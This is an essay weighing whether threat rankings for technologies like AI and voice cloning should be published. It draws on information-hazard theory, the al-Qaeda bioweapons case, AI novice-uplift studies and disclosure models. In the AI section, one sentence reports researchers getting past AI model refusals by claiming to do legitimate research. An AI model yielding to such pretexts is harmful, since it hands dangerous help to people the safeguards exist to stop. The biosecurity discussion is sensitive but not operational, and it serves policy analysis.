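# Should Threat Rankings for Emerging Technologies Be Published or Restricted?

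## What a threat ranking contains and how it can be released

A threat ranking is an ordered or scored list of ways in which people could use a technology to cause harm. Governments, research institutes and AI developers draw up these lists to decide which defences to build first. Publishing a ranking lets banks, hospitals, police forces and software firms prepare for the threats near the top, and it lets outside experts find mistakes. It also shows would-be attackers what well-informed defenders fear most. Keeping the ranking secret avoids that danger, but it leaves few people able to act on the ranking and even fewer able to check it.

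The holder of a threat ranking can usually publish some parts and withhold others. A ministry could release the list of threats without the scores, or the method without the list. Which parts it should release depends on how useful each one is to each kind of reader.

### The parts of a ranking

A complete ranking has seven parts, though many rankings lack one or two of them.

| Part | What a defender learns | What an attacker learns |
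|---|---|---|
| List of threats | Which misuses to plan for, including any that nobody had taken charge of | Options they had not thought of |
| Order | Where to spend first | Which options experts take most seriously |
| Scores | How large the gaps are, and whether likelihood or harm accounts for a high place | Which options look feasible as well as damaging |
| Scenarios | What to rehearse, and who would have to respond | The outline of a plan, if the scenario is detailed enough |
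| Reasons | Whether a judgement still holds when conditions change | Which obstacles experts think matter, and which have gone |
| Judgements about weak defences | What to repair | Where an attempt would probably succeed |
| Method | Whether to trust the result, and how to repeat the exercise elsewhere | Little directly, beyond a way to run the same exercise |

An attacker who already knows every item on a threat ranking can still learn from its order. A patient reader could collect most of the items from newspapers, but the order reflects the judgement of people who have compared them. Even a ranking of publicly known threats can therefore lead to *signposting*, which means drawing an attacker's attention to an option they had overlooked or underrated.

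Scenarios carry a different danger. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguish the idea of an attack from the details of carrying it out, and point out that a lack of these details has historically held back weapons programmes, especially poorly funded ones. They also distinguish malicious readers from careless ones, who might try an idea without seeing or caring about the damage it could do. A planner who writes a scenario for an emergency exercise has to describe the crisis that hospitals or banks would face, but can usually leave out how the attacker caused it.

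The length of a passage is a poor guide to its danger. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, observe that many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous because it removes the most difficulty. If the explanation for a single score mentions that an obstacle has recently disappeared, that sentence could be more dangerous than the entire ranked list.

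Judgements about weak defences are the most obviously sensitive part of a threat ranking, and a defender can reveal them through its spending even if it publishes nothing. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, modelled a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who chooses a target after the defender has spent its money. Extra spending on a weak site reduces the loss if it is attacked, but may also attract an attack by revealing the weakness. If each extra pound buys no more protection at a weak site than at a strong one, the defender in Powell's model generally keeps the weaknesses secret by spending in the same way whatever they are. If weak sites are easier to protect, the defender may spend more on them despite the risk of revealing them. A ministry that hides its ranking but publishes a detailed security budget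 may therefore still reveal much of what it believes about its weak defences.

### Scoring by likelihood and impact

Many rankings get their order from two judgements: how likely a threat is within some period, and how much harm it would do. The simplest scheme rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies. An institute that studied voice-cloning software, which imitates a person's speech from recordings, might arrive at something like this invented example:

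| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls to bank helplines | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Fake calls to relatives asking for money | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Fake emergency announcement | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Fake statement by a company's chief executive | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Forged recording offered as court evidence | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Two of these threats score 10 for opposite reasons. Calls to relatives are common but cost each victim a limited sum, while a fake emergency announcement is improbable but could be disastrous. A phone company would prepare for them quite differently, so releasing only the final column withholds information that defenders could use. It also keeps attackers from seeing which of the two would do more damage.

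Multiplication also assumes that a 4 is twice a 2, and on many scales it isn't. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives likelihood bands that run from below 0.2% to above 25%, and under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) each band is roughly five times as likely as the one beneath it. Suppose the voice-cloning ranking used bands like these, and suppose also that each step in impact meant ten times the harm. Expected harm would then be proportional to

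5^L × 10^I,

where L is the likelihood score and I the impact score. The emergency announcement comes to 5² × 10⁵, or 2,500,000 units. Calls to bank helplines come to 5⁴ × 10³, or 625,000, and calls to relatives to 5⁵ × 10², or 312,500. The announcement has moved from joint second to first, with four times the expected harm of the threat that used to lead, and nobody has changed their mind about any of the threats. Readers who get the order without the method have no way of noticing this.

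### A ranking published in full

In February 2019, researchers at University College London and the university's Dawes Centre for Future Crime held a two-day workshop, AI & Future Crime, to rank the crimes that AI might make possible over the next fifteen years or so. The organisers made their results, method and reasons public in 2020. The ranking records what one group of specialists worried about in 2019, so it is not a guide to today's threats.

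The thirty-one participants were fourteen academics, ten people from the public sector (police, defence and government) and seven from companies. They worked in small groups and judged each crime on four dimensions. *Harm* meant damage to victims or to society. *Criminal profit* meant how far the crime would achieve its aim, such as making money, spreading terror or ruining someone's reputation. *Achievability* meant whether the necessary technology, data and skill were available. Despite the name, a high *defeatability* rating meant that a crime was hard to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The organisers told the groups to rate each dimension separately, so when they judged harm, for instance, they assumed the crime had succeeded.

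Delegates gave no marks directly. They placed sticky notes on a grid of sixteen squares, in columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one, which made them pick out a few extreme cases and spared them from arguing over the order of the middling ones. The organisers then scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, averaged across the groups and put the four dimensions on a common scale. They combined the results as

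severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit).

The formula adds achievability and defeatability to estimate how likely a crime is to succeed, and adds harm and profit to estimate its effect. The score is the smaller of the two sums, so a high sum cannot make up for a low one. For example, a crime with sums of 2 and −1 scores −1. Multiplying likelihood by impact lets a high value partly offset a low one.

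The exercise produced a list of eighteen crimes. Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked highest, with high ratings on all four dimensions. The others in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, fraudulent messages tailored to each victim, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Forged art and music ranked last, partly because AI had little ability to produce them in 2019.

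The organisers withheld nothing, including their views on which crimes would be hard to stop. They plotted harm against defeatability and suggested that money might be best spent on crimes that were very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. A criminal could have used the same chart to find harmful crimes that were hard to defeat. It is doubtful how much that would have helped, since the organisers had taken their examples from academic papers, news reports and fiction, and described them in broad terms. They added only a comparison of the crimes, and it was rough. They had too little data to analyse disagreement among the groups, and they regarded their weighting of the four dimensions as only broadly indicative. They also sorted the crimes into eight levels, to avoid a false impression of precision rather than for security. Publishing broad groups instead of exact ranks or scores is known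 as *banding*, and it can serve either purpose.

### How attackers differ from floods

Engineers developed this style of risk assessment for systems such as reactors, which behave the same way whatever the assessment concludes. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that it goes wrong when the danger comes from people who can learn and change their plans. They imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. One attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences there, avoids the bottom two as unlikely to work, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts rated most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what would work, picks whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed. In that case the experts are right whatever they put at the top, and a list in random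 order would have been just as accurate.

Both stories require the attacker to see the ranking. A further example from Brown and Cox does not, and it limits what secrecy can achieve. Everyone knows that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and that either, if it succeeded against no defence, would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000 by concentrating on it, or cut the toll of both to 200,000 by dividing the budget. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should apparently put everything into B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.4 it won't, and the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then:

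- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- dividing the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Dividing the budget is better even though no ranking has leaked. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found the same contrast in a model of many sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the priority sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

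The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, and the National Research Council set up a committee to review it. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who sat on that committee, objected in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the assessment assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as one might to an earthquake or a reactor failure. Multiplying enough small probabilities along a chain of such choices produces a tiny estimate of risk, however many people the attack would kill. They argued that the same method would have made the risk of the 11 September 2001 attacks look insignificant.

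Because attackers adapt, publication can sometimes deter them. In the example with plans A and B, neither plan would work 28% of the time, and an attacker who could learn the truth about both would then give up. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders may sometimes reduce a threat by revealing credible information about their countermeasures, which is not possible with a flood.

### Information hazards

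Publishing a threat ranking can create what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an *information hazard*. He defines this as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information could cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of a ranking's contents will be wrong, and the definition doesn't cover those. A mistaken score that leads attackers to pursue something useless is therefore not an information hazard, though it may also waste defenders' money.

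Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to rankings. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as a blueprint, and is most likely to appear in an overly detailed scenario. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. The list of threats creates an idea hazard if it contains a new idea.

An *attention hazard* requires no new information. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who points to the most potent ones shortens that search. The better defenders become at concentrating on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. This hazard is the one most closely tied to rankings, and it makes a careful ranking more dangerous to publish than a careless one.

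The other two types fit more loosely. A *template hazard* arises when people copy a model, such as a rival firm's processes or a bad role model's conduct, and an attacker might likewise copy a ranking's method. A *signalling hazard* arises when an act of communication reveals something about the sender. Bostrom's examples concern reputation, as when serious academics avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, but the holder of a ranking also sends signals by what it leaves out, since a gap in a numbered list makes readers curious about the missing entry. Bostrom thinks clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

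Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to estimate how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard, and he warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

### Five forms of release

Lewis and colleagues object to treating such decisions as a contest between openness and secrecy, since the right amount of either depends on who might use the information. They recommend disclosing hazardous material in whatever manner most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. The holder of a ranking has five basic ways of attempting this:

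- Full release: anyone can read every part of the ranking.
- Partial release: everyone gets the same reduced version, for example bands without scores.
- Tiered release: different audiences get different amounts of detail, with checks on who sees the most.
- Delayed release: the holder publishes on a set date, or once a defence works.
- Restricted release: only approved people see the ranking, and the public sees none of it.

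Holders of a ranking can combine release methods. For example, they could publish the bands immediately, give the scores to vetted hospitals and promise to release the scenarios in two years. Tiered release is attractive when a few readers could do most of the good. Crawford and colleagues note that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher secures almost all of the benefit and avoids most of the risk.

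The original Bioterrorism Risk Assessment was classified SECRET, and the government later declassified portions so that the National Research Council could publish its review. According to Parnell and colleagues, the council's committee found errors in the mathematics and complained that the people who were supposed to use the results could not see the assumptions behind them. The committee was able to find these faults only because the department had asked for a review.

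## Judging whether a ranking would lead attackers to new ideas

Keeping a threat ranking secret prevents signposting only if the ranking would have given some attacker a new idea or led them to take an old one more seriously. Evidence on this is scarce because attackers rarely write down where their ideas came from. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, did.

### Al-Qaeda's message of April 1999

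On 15 April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. He said that despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda's leaders had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying repeatedly that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He also thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very difficult to defend against. He advised Atef that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and attached a reading list taken from the book.

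The message became public by chance. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from Atef's office. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of the computers. Pita and Gunaratna (Combating Terrorism Center, 2009) reproduced much of the message in a history of the group's biological programme.

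Zawahiri did not say which enemy he meant. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, links the remark to William Cohen, then US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on national television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg considers this a great exaggeration and argues that such exaggerations aroused interest in biological weapons among the wrong audiences. Pita and Gunaratna call the link to Cohen only a possibility.

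Taken at face value, the message describes signposting almost exactly. Biological weapons were already publicly known in 1999, and Zawahiri's reading list consisted of published books and journal articles. American officials had drawn attention to the weapons and said they were easy to make. In a threat ranking, that judgement would appear as a high score for likelihood or achievability.

### Rival explanations

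George Tenet, the director of the CIA at the time, gave a different account in his memoirs. He thought that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, al-Qaeda was imitating an attack and did not need a warning to give it the idea.

Al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons may predate both events. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, describes an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. The group's leaders wanted a nuclear weapon to deter the United States, and sellers apparently swindled them several times. Wesley suggests they may have begun the biological programme around 1999 because the nuclear one had stalled, or because they wanted to see what other weapons could offer.

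These accounts are compatible. Al-Qaeda was trying to buy uranium years before Cohen's broadcast, so no American warning made it want weapons of mass destruction. But the warnings could still have turned its interest towards biological weapons, and signposting usually means this kind of change in an attacker's choice of method, rather than in motive.

No one can say how much the warnings contributed. Zawahiri was trying to interest a colleague in a project, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it whether or not it was his own reason. The subject had also been discussed so much in public that Terrorism Monitor's *Al-Qaeda and WMD* said it would be more surprising if terrorists did *not* try to acquire such weapons. If dozens of officials and journalists were giving the same warning, it would have made little difference if any one of them had stayed silent.

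### From interest to ability

Al-Qaeda's interest produced very little. Atef and Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to Leitenberg, the early work was on a chemical weapon, and after several months Zawahiri dismissed it as wasted effort and money. He then recruited a specialist, as he had advised. This was the Pakistani microbiologist Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe, failed to get the dangerous strain he wanted and complained about the shortage of funds. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The next recruit, a Malaysian former army officer named Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked in a laboratory at Kandahar for only some months before the invasion drove al-Qaeda out.

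Leitenberg concludes that the group apparently never obtained a usable pathogen. A US presidential commission took the programme more seriously. It found in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence analysts had assumed before the war, but acknowledged that some of the reporting might be unreliable.

Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and better equipment than al-Qaeda, but it also failed to produce biological weapons after four years of trying, and killed people with nerve gas instead. An attacker did succeed in 2001, posting anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was a government scientist who worked on anthrax, and he would have learned nothing from a threat ranking.

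Cohen's warning may therefore have attracted al-Qaeda to something it could not do. The wasted effort should not be counted as a benefit, because spending a few thousand dollars on the programme did not delay the attacks of September 2001, which the same leaders were preparing at the time. Nobody in 1997 could have relied on al-Qaeda to fail either, since the programme might have succeeded with a better-qualified recruit or a few more years in Afghanistan.

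### How armed groups choose their methods

Researchers who study terrorism have generally found that armed groups are conservative about weapons. Most copy methods that have worked for others, chiefly guns and bombs, and prefer a reliable weapon to a more destructive one that might not work, since they can lose members, money and reputation in a failed attack. Such groups would probably ignore an untried method even if a government ranked it first. News of a successful attack would influence them more, which supports Tenet's explanation. That explanation does not fully account for al-Qaeda's behaviour, though, because the group later sought the type of weapon with which Aum Shinrikyo had failed.

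Leitenberg identifies three groups that did adopt new methods: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. All of them recruited graduates and looked for people with particular training. To judge which groups might act on an unfamiliar idea, an assessor could start by finding out whom they recruit. But specialists do not guarantee success. Leitenberg also describes two attempts by insurgents in Iraq to make basic chemical weapons in 2002 and 2003, which both failed even though the insurgents had chemists to help them. Iraq's own government had tried a similar task from 1971 to 1978 and failed.

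Attackers also care about things that a ranking by likelihood and impact leaves out. Wesley draws on a manuscript by a man said to have sat on al-Qaeda's ruling council. The man recalled arguments over how the victims and their government, sympathisers abroad and perhaps some of al-Qaeda's own members would react to the use of weapons of mass destruction. A threat that defenders put first because it would kill the most people may be unattractive to a group that depends on public support, though it might appeal to a cult that expects the world to end.

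### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that is hard to write down or teach, such as a cook's sense of when dough is ready. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has long argued that it is crucial to making biological weapons, and that lacking it helps explain why states and terrorists have struggled to make them. She discusses this in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. If she is right, a published ranking could make an attacker much more interested in biology without making him much more capable of building a weapon.

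Brent and McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, reject this reassurance in a 2025 paper that *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises. They think that what people call tacit knowledge is a set of separate abilities, many of which a teacher or an AI model could put into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. Breivik, who had no scientific training, learned from the internet how to make his bomb and solved a series of practical problems by himself. Brent and McKelvey judge that his work was more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses. The case shows how far a determined amateur can get alone, but it is weak evidence for signposting because Breivik chose one of the most familiar weapons in terrorism.

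In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) agree in part with both sides. They sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. An assessor deciding whether an entry in a threat ranking is safe to publish therefore needs to know whether the threat requires routine technique or expert judgement, not just that it requires laboratory skill.

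### Whether AI has lowered the barrier

AI models do well on written tests of practical knowledge, though these tests can cover only what someone has managed to write down. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions that are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored above 63%, the level of a strong PhD-holder, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

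Models can also help beginners with work done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to thirteen hours to work on complex biology problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

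The benefit was much smaller in hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that stood in for making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

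These figures do not rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI users also tended to get further through each procedure before stopping.

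Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later used the participants' chat records and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) concentrated on a task that began with a choice of materials. The original data seemed to show that 56 AI users had chosen correctly but only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded, which suggested that poor hands-on skill had stopped the rest. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and the success rate among those 29 was 41%. Some failures that looked like clumsiness had followed from the models' bad advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

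The trial therefore probably understates what a beginner could do with AI today. But it also left out a stage at which AI advice may be less useful, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. Rauf Ahmed's search, by contrast, failed before he had anything to work on. In August 2026, Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

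AI raises the risk of publishing a ranking in one way and lowers it in another. Careless warnings could do only limited damage in 1999 because al-Qaeda's ability fell short of its interest, and AI is narrowing that gap. But a person who can ask a chatbot which threats worry experts gains less from an official list. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and these safeguards have improved, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers getting past them with simple tricks, such as claiming to do legitimate research.

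### Do capable attackers already know?

People who favour publication often argue that attackers capable of carrying out a serious threat already know about it. This is largely true of states, because a government with a weapons programme employs specialists who can draw up their own ranking. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes more generally that withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other governments mostly have to deter a state. A hostile state could still learn from a rival's ranking which of its own options the rival fears most or has neglected.

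The reply also holds for people who misuse their own profession. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which the AI company Anthropic found users of its Claude models doing worrying biological research. All five involved scientists, who would not have needed a ranking to learn about their own field. These are only the cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish, so amateurs may be attempting such research too.

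A group can be very capable at one kind of attack and ignorant of another, as al-Qaeda was in 1999. It had money, followers and educated leaders, including Zawahiri, a surgeon, and had been trying to buy nuclear material for years. Yet by Zawahiri's account, its leaders had overlooked biological weapons until their enemies kept mentioning them.

Lone amateurs would learn the most from a ranking, but they can do the least with it when a threat requires rare skills or materials. Signposting is most dangerous when it reaches people who have the resources to pursue an idea but too little expertise to have thought of it themselves. In biology, these people may be a small number of organised groups. For voice cloning, they could include almost anyone with a laptop, because the software does the skilled work.

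### The missing record

Historians can study Zawahiri's message only because somebody took a computer from an office in Kabul and sold it to a reporter. If American officials had kept quiet and al-Qaeda had never considered biological weapons as a result, there would have been no message to find. When secrecy works, it leaves no record, so people who favour it cannot list the attacks it has prevented.

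Records of harmless publication are almost as rare. Thousands of people with violent intentions may have watched Cohen's broadcast and done nothing, and none of them had any reason to write that down. In the al-Qaeda case, an attacker credited his enemy's warnings with giving him an idea, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. The shortage of similar cases is not good evidence that it is rare, because others may have taken ideas from official warnings without mentioning the source.

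### Questions for an assessor

Without a reliable general rate, an assessor has to examine a ranking entry by entry. Four questions cover most of what matters:

- Is the threat already widely discussed? The discussion has to be in places where attackers would come across it, and a few specialist articles may not count. One check is to ask outsiders with roughly an attacker's knowledge to list the threats they can think of, without showing them the ranking.
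- Which actors would learn something? The answer should name types of people, such as organised fraudsters or a particular extremist movement, because "bad actors" in general have nothing in common except their intentions.
- Would an official rank add credibility? An idea that has sat unnoticed among hundreds of others on internet forums looks more promising once a government has put it first. Zawahiri noticed who was worried, and how often they said so.
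- Could the attacker act on it? This depends on money, materials and skill, including whatever skill AI can now supply.

Suppose the institute in the invented example applies these questions to the two entries in its ranking of voice-cloning threats that tied under the simple scoring scheme.

| Question | Fake calls to relatives | Fake emergency announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Already widely discussed? | Yes, in the news and in police warnings | Mostly among specialists |
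| Who would learn something? | Hardly anyone, since fraudsters already do it | Hoaxers and some extremist groups |
| Would a rank add credibility? | Very little, since fraudsters know what they earn | Yes, especially first place |
| Could they act on it? | Yes, easily | Partly: imitating the voice is easy, but reaching the public is harder |

Criminals can already carry out the calls to relatives, but publishing that entry would teach them nothing. The emergency announcement needs more thought because the idea would be new to some readers and a high rank would encourage them. The remaining obstacle is access to a broadcasting or alert system. If that access is well protected, the institute might reasonably publish the entry now. It would still have to consider how long the protection will last, because it cannot take the idea back from people who have read it.

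## Calculating when publication lowers expected harm

An entry can give attackers an idea and still be worth publishing, provided that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. To compare the two effects, an assessor can start from expected loss, the average harm per year:

L = Σ (a × s × h)

For each threat, *a* is the probability that someone attempts it in a given year, *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm if it does. Σ means the sum over all threats. Publication can raise *a* for a listed threat by signposting it to attackers, and it can lower *s* by prompting someone to build a defence.

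### One threat over several years

Suppose an attack has a 0.10 probability of being attempted each year, a 0.5 chance of success, and causes 100 units of harm if it succeeds. The expected harm is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units a year. Publication immediately raises the probability of an attempt to 0.15, which raises the expected harm to 7.5. A year later, a new defence cuts the chance of success to 0.3, which lowers the expected harm to 4.5.

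That is slightly better than the original 5. Publication adds 2.5 units of expected harm in the first year and prevents only 0.5 in each later year, so it takes five more years to offset the increase. Publication lowers total expected harm only after the sixth year.

The delay matters so much because attackers can react to a document faster than defenders can build something. The time between publication of a threat and the working of the defence against it is the *exposure window*, which here lasts one year. If publication multiplies the attack probability by r, and the defence leaves a fraction q of the original chance of success, then

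recovery time = exposure window × (r − 1) / (1 − rq).

In the example, r is 1.5 and q is 0.6, which gives 0.5 / 0.1, or five times the exposure window. If rq is 1 or more, the defence never makes up the loss, however quickly it arrives. Here attacks are 1.5 times as common, so the defence must cut their chance of success by more than a third to make up the loss at all.

The formula for recovery time does not include the size of the harm. Two experts who agree about r and q should therefore agree on the recovery time, even if one thinks an attack would cause 100 units of harm and the other thinks 100 million. They would still disagree about how much was at stake during the exposure window. "Recovery" is also only an average. If publication leads to a disaster in the first year, a lower risk in the seventh does not help the victims.

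### New attacks and diverted attacks

The calculation assumed that the added attackers would otherwise have done nothing. If they instead switch from another threat, for which *s* × *h* is 20, there are 0.05 fewer attempts a year at that threat, which saves 1 unit a year. The extra loss in the first year falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the saving in each later year rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so recovering the first-year loss takes one year.

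| Change to the example | Extra loss before the defence works | Yearly saving afterwards | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 years |
| Defence takes three months | 0.625 | 0.5 | 15 months |
| Defence takes three years | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15 years |
| Defence cuts *s* only to 0.35 | 2.5 | −0.25 | Never |
| Attackers lose interest once the defence works, and *a* returns to 0.10 | 2.5 | 2 | 15 months |
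| Added attacks diverted from a threat with *s* × *h* of 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 year |

If the attackers had given up a worse threat, with an *s* × *h* of 60, publication would have reduced the total loss immediately. But diversion can also cancel the benefit of a defence. Once the defence works, an attempt at the published threat does 30 units of harm on average instead of 50. If all the attackers then move to a neighbouring threat that does 40 on average, the yearly loss becomes 0.15 × 40, or 6 units, more than before publication.

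A defence may also reach only some of the people who need it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which proposes a framework for deciding when to release AI systems, describes a model of this problem for software flaws. In the model, an update protects only the users who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers work out the flaw. If half the targets in the example adopt the defence, the average chance of success is 0.4 and the yearly loss is 6. If attackers can tell which targets did not adopt it and attack only those, the chance of success stays at 0.5 and the loss at 7.5.

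### What would have happened anyway

These calculations assume that nothing changes without publication, but attackers may find a threat by themselves. Suppose they would have done so after two years, raising the attack probability to 0.15. From the third year, expected harm would be 7.5 units a year under secrecy and 4.5 under publication. Publication would then make up for its extra harm twenty months after the defence began to work, instead of five years.

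Defenders may not need publication either. If a private warning to a few firms would have produced the same defence while leaving the attack probability at 0.10, the yearly loss would be only 3 units. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) studied when governments should share information that terrorists could use. They recommend asking what full openness adds to selective sharing, but doubt that selective sharing works well when officials don't know which experts they need.

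Shapiro and Siegel also offer a way to avoid estimating attack probabilities directly. In their simplest model there is one target, which the attackers may or may not know about. Releasing information makes it certain that they know, but also makes an attack less likely to succeed. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) shows that the government should release the information if the probability that attackers already know exceeds

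expected loss from an attack after release / expected loss from an attack before release.

With the figures in the example, the threshold is (0.3 × 100) / (0.5 × 100), or 0.6. The government should publish if it is more than 60% sure that the attackers already know. The model also includes the political backlash against a government that publishes details of a target that is then attacked. If officials count that backlash as adding a tenth to the harm, the threshold rises to 66%.

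Under this rule, the defence improves as soon as the information comes out, so there is no exposure window. A holder who expects a long delay before the defence improves should require more certainty than the rule does. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging what attackers know by asking whether a passer-by could notice the weakness or an internet search would find it. Anyone can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals through a city, but if airport swabs routinely missed a class of explosives, finding that out would probably take substantial research.

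Another of their models suits the release of data or methods, which could help both attackers and defenders look for undiscovered weaknesses. Suppose a system has 100 possible weaknesses, attackers and defenders each examine five a month, and an attacker must examine twenty to find a good one. This takes four months, by which time the defenders have fixed twenty, so the probability that the attacker's chosen weakness is still open is 0.8. If release doubles both sides' speed, the attacker finishes in two months, but the defenders have again fixed twenty, so the probability stays at 0.8. If release doubles the attacker's speed but triples the defenders', the defenders fix thirty in those two months and the probability falls to 0.7.

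Shapiro and Siegel think defenders will usually gain more speed, because a whole society has more analysts than a terrorist group. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) similarly uses game theory to find that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting wide scrutiny. Neither conclusion helps much with a threat that outsiders can understand but cannot fix.

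### When openness deters or diverts attackers

Game theorists try to work out the probability of an attack from what attackers want and know. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides protection among several targets without knowing exactly what the attacker values. The attacker sees how well each target is protected and attacks the one with the highest value multiplied by the chance of success. Spending more on a target always makes it safer, though with diminishing returns, and no amount makes it completely safe.

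Under these assumptions, the defender should make its protection public. Bier (2005) explains in an earlier summary, also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, that a defender who discloses its protection can still choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret, so it need not do worse. It may do better, because an attacker who sees strong protection around the most valuable targets may choose a less damaging one.

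If the model includes the attacker's expected losses from an attempt, the attacker may also give up altogether. Suppose an attacker values harm as the defender does and puts those losses, including the risk of arrest, at 35 units. In the worked example, an attempt was worth 50 units before the defence and 30 afterwards, so it is no longer worthwhile. The attacker has to hear about the defence to know that.

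In this model, a defender can protect a target too well, because doing so diverts the attacker to something more important. The defender may therefore prefer to leave the first target weaker, even if extra protection is free. When each target has its own defender, the defenders can end up in a wasteful race, each paying partly to push the attacker towards the others. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some of the risk to private carriers when it made its mail more secure. A published ranking could start such a race among banks, although some defences, such as measures that stop a computer virus spreading, also protect other targets.

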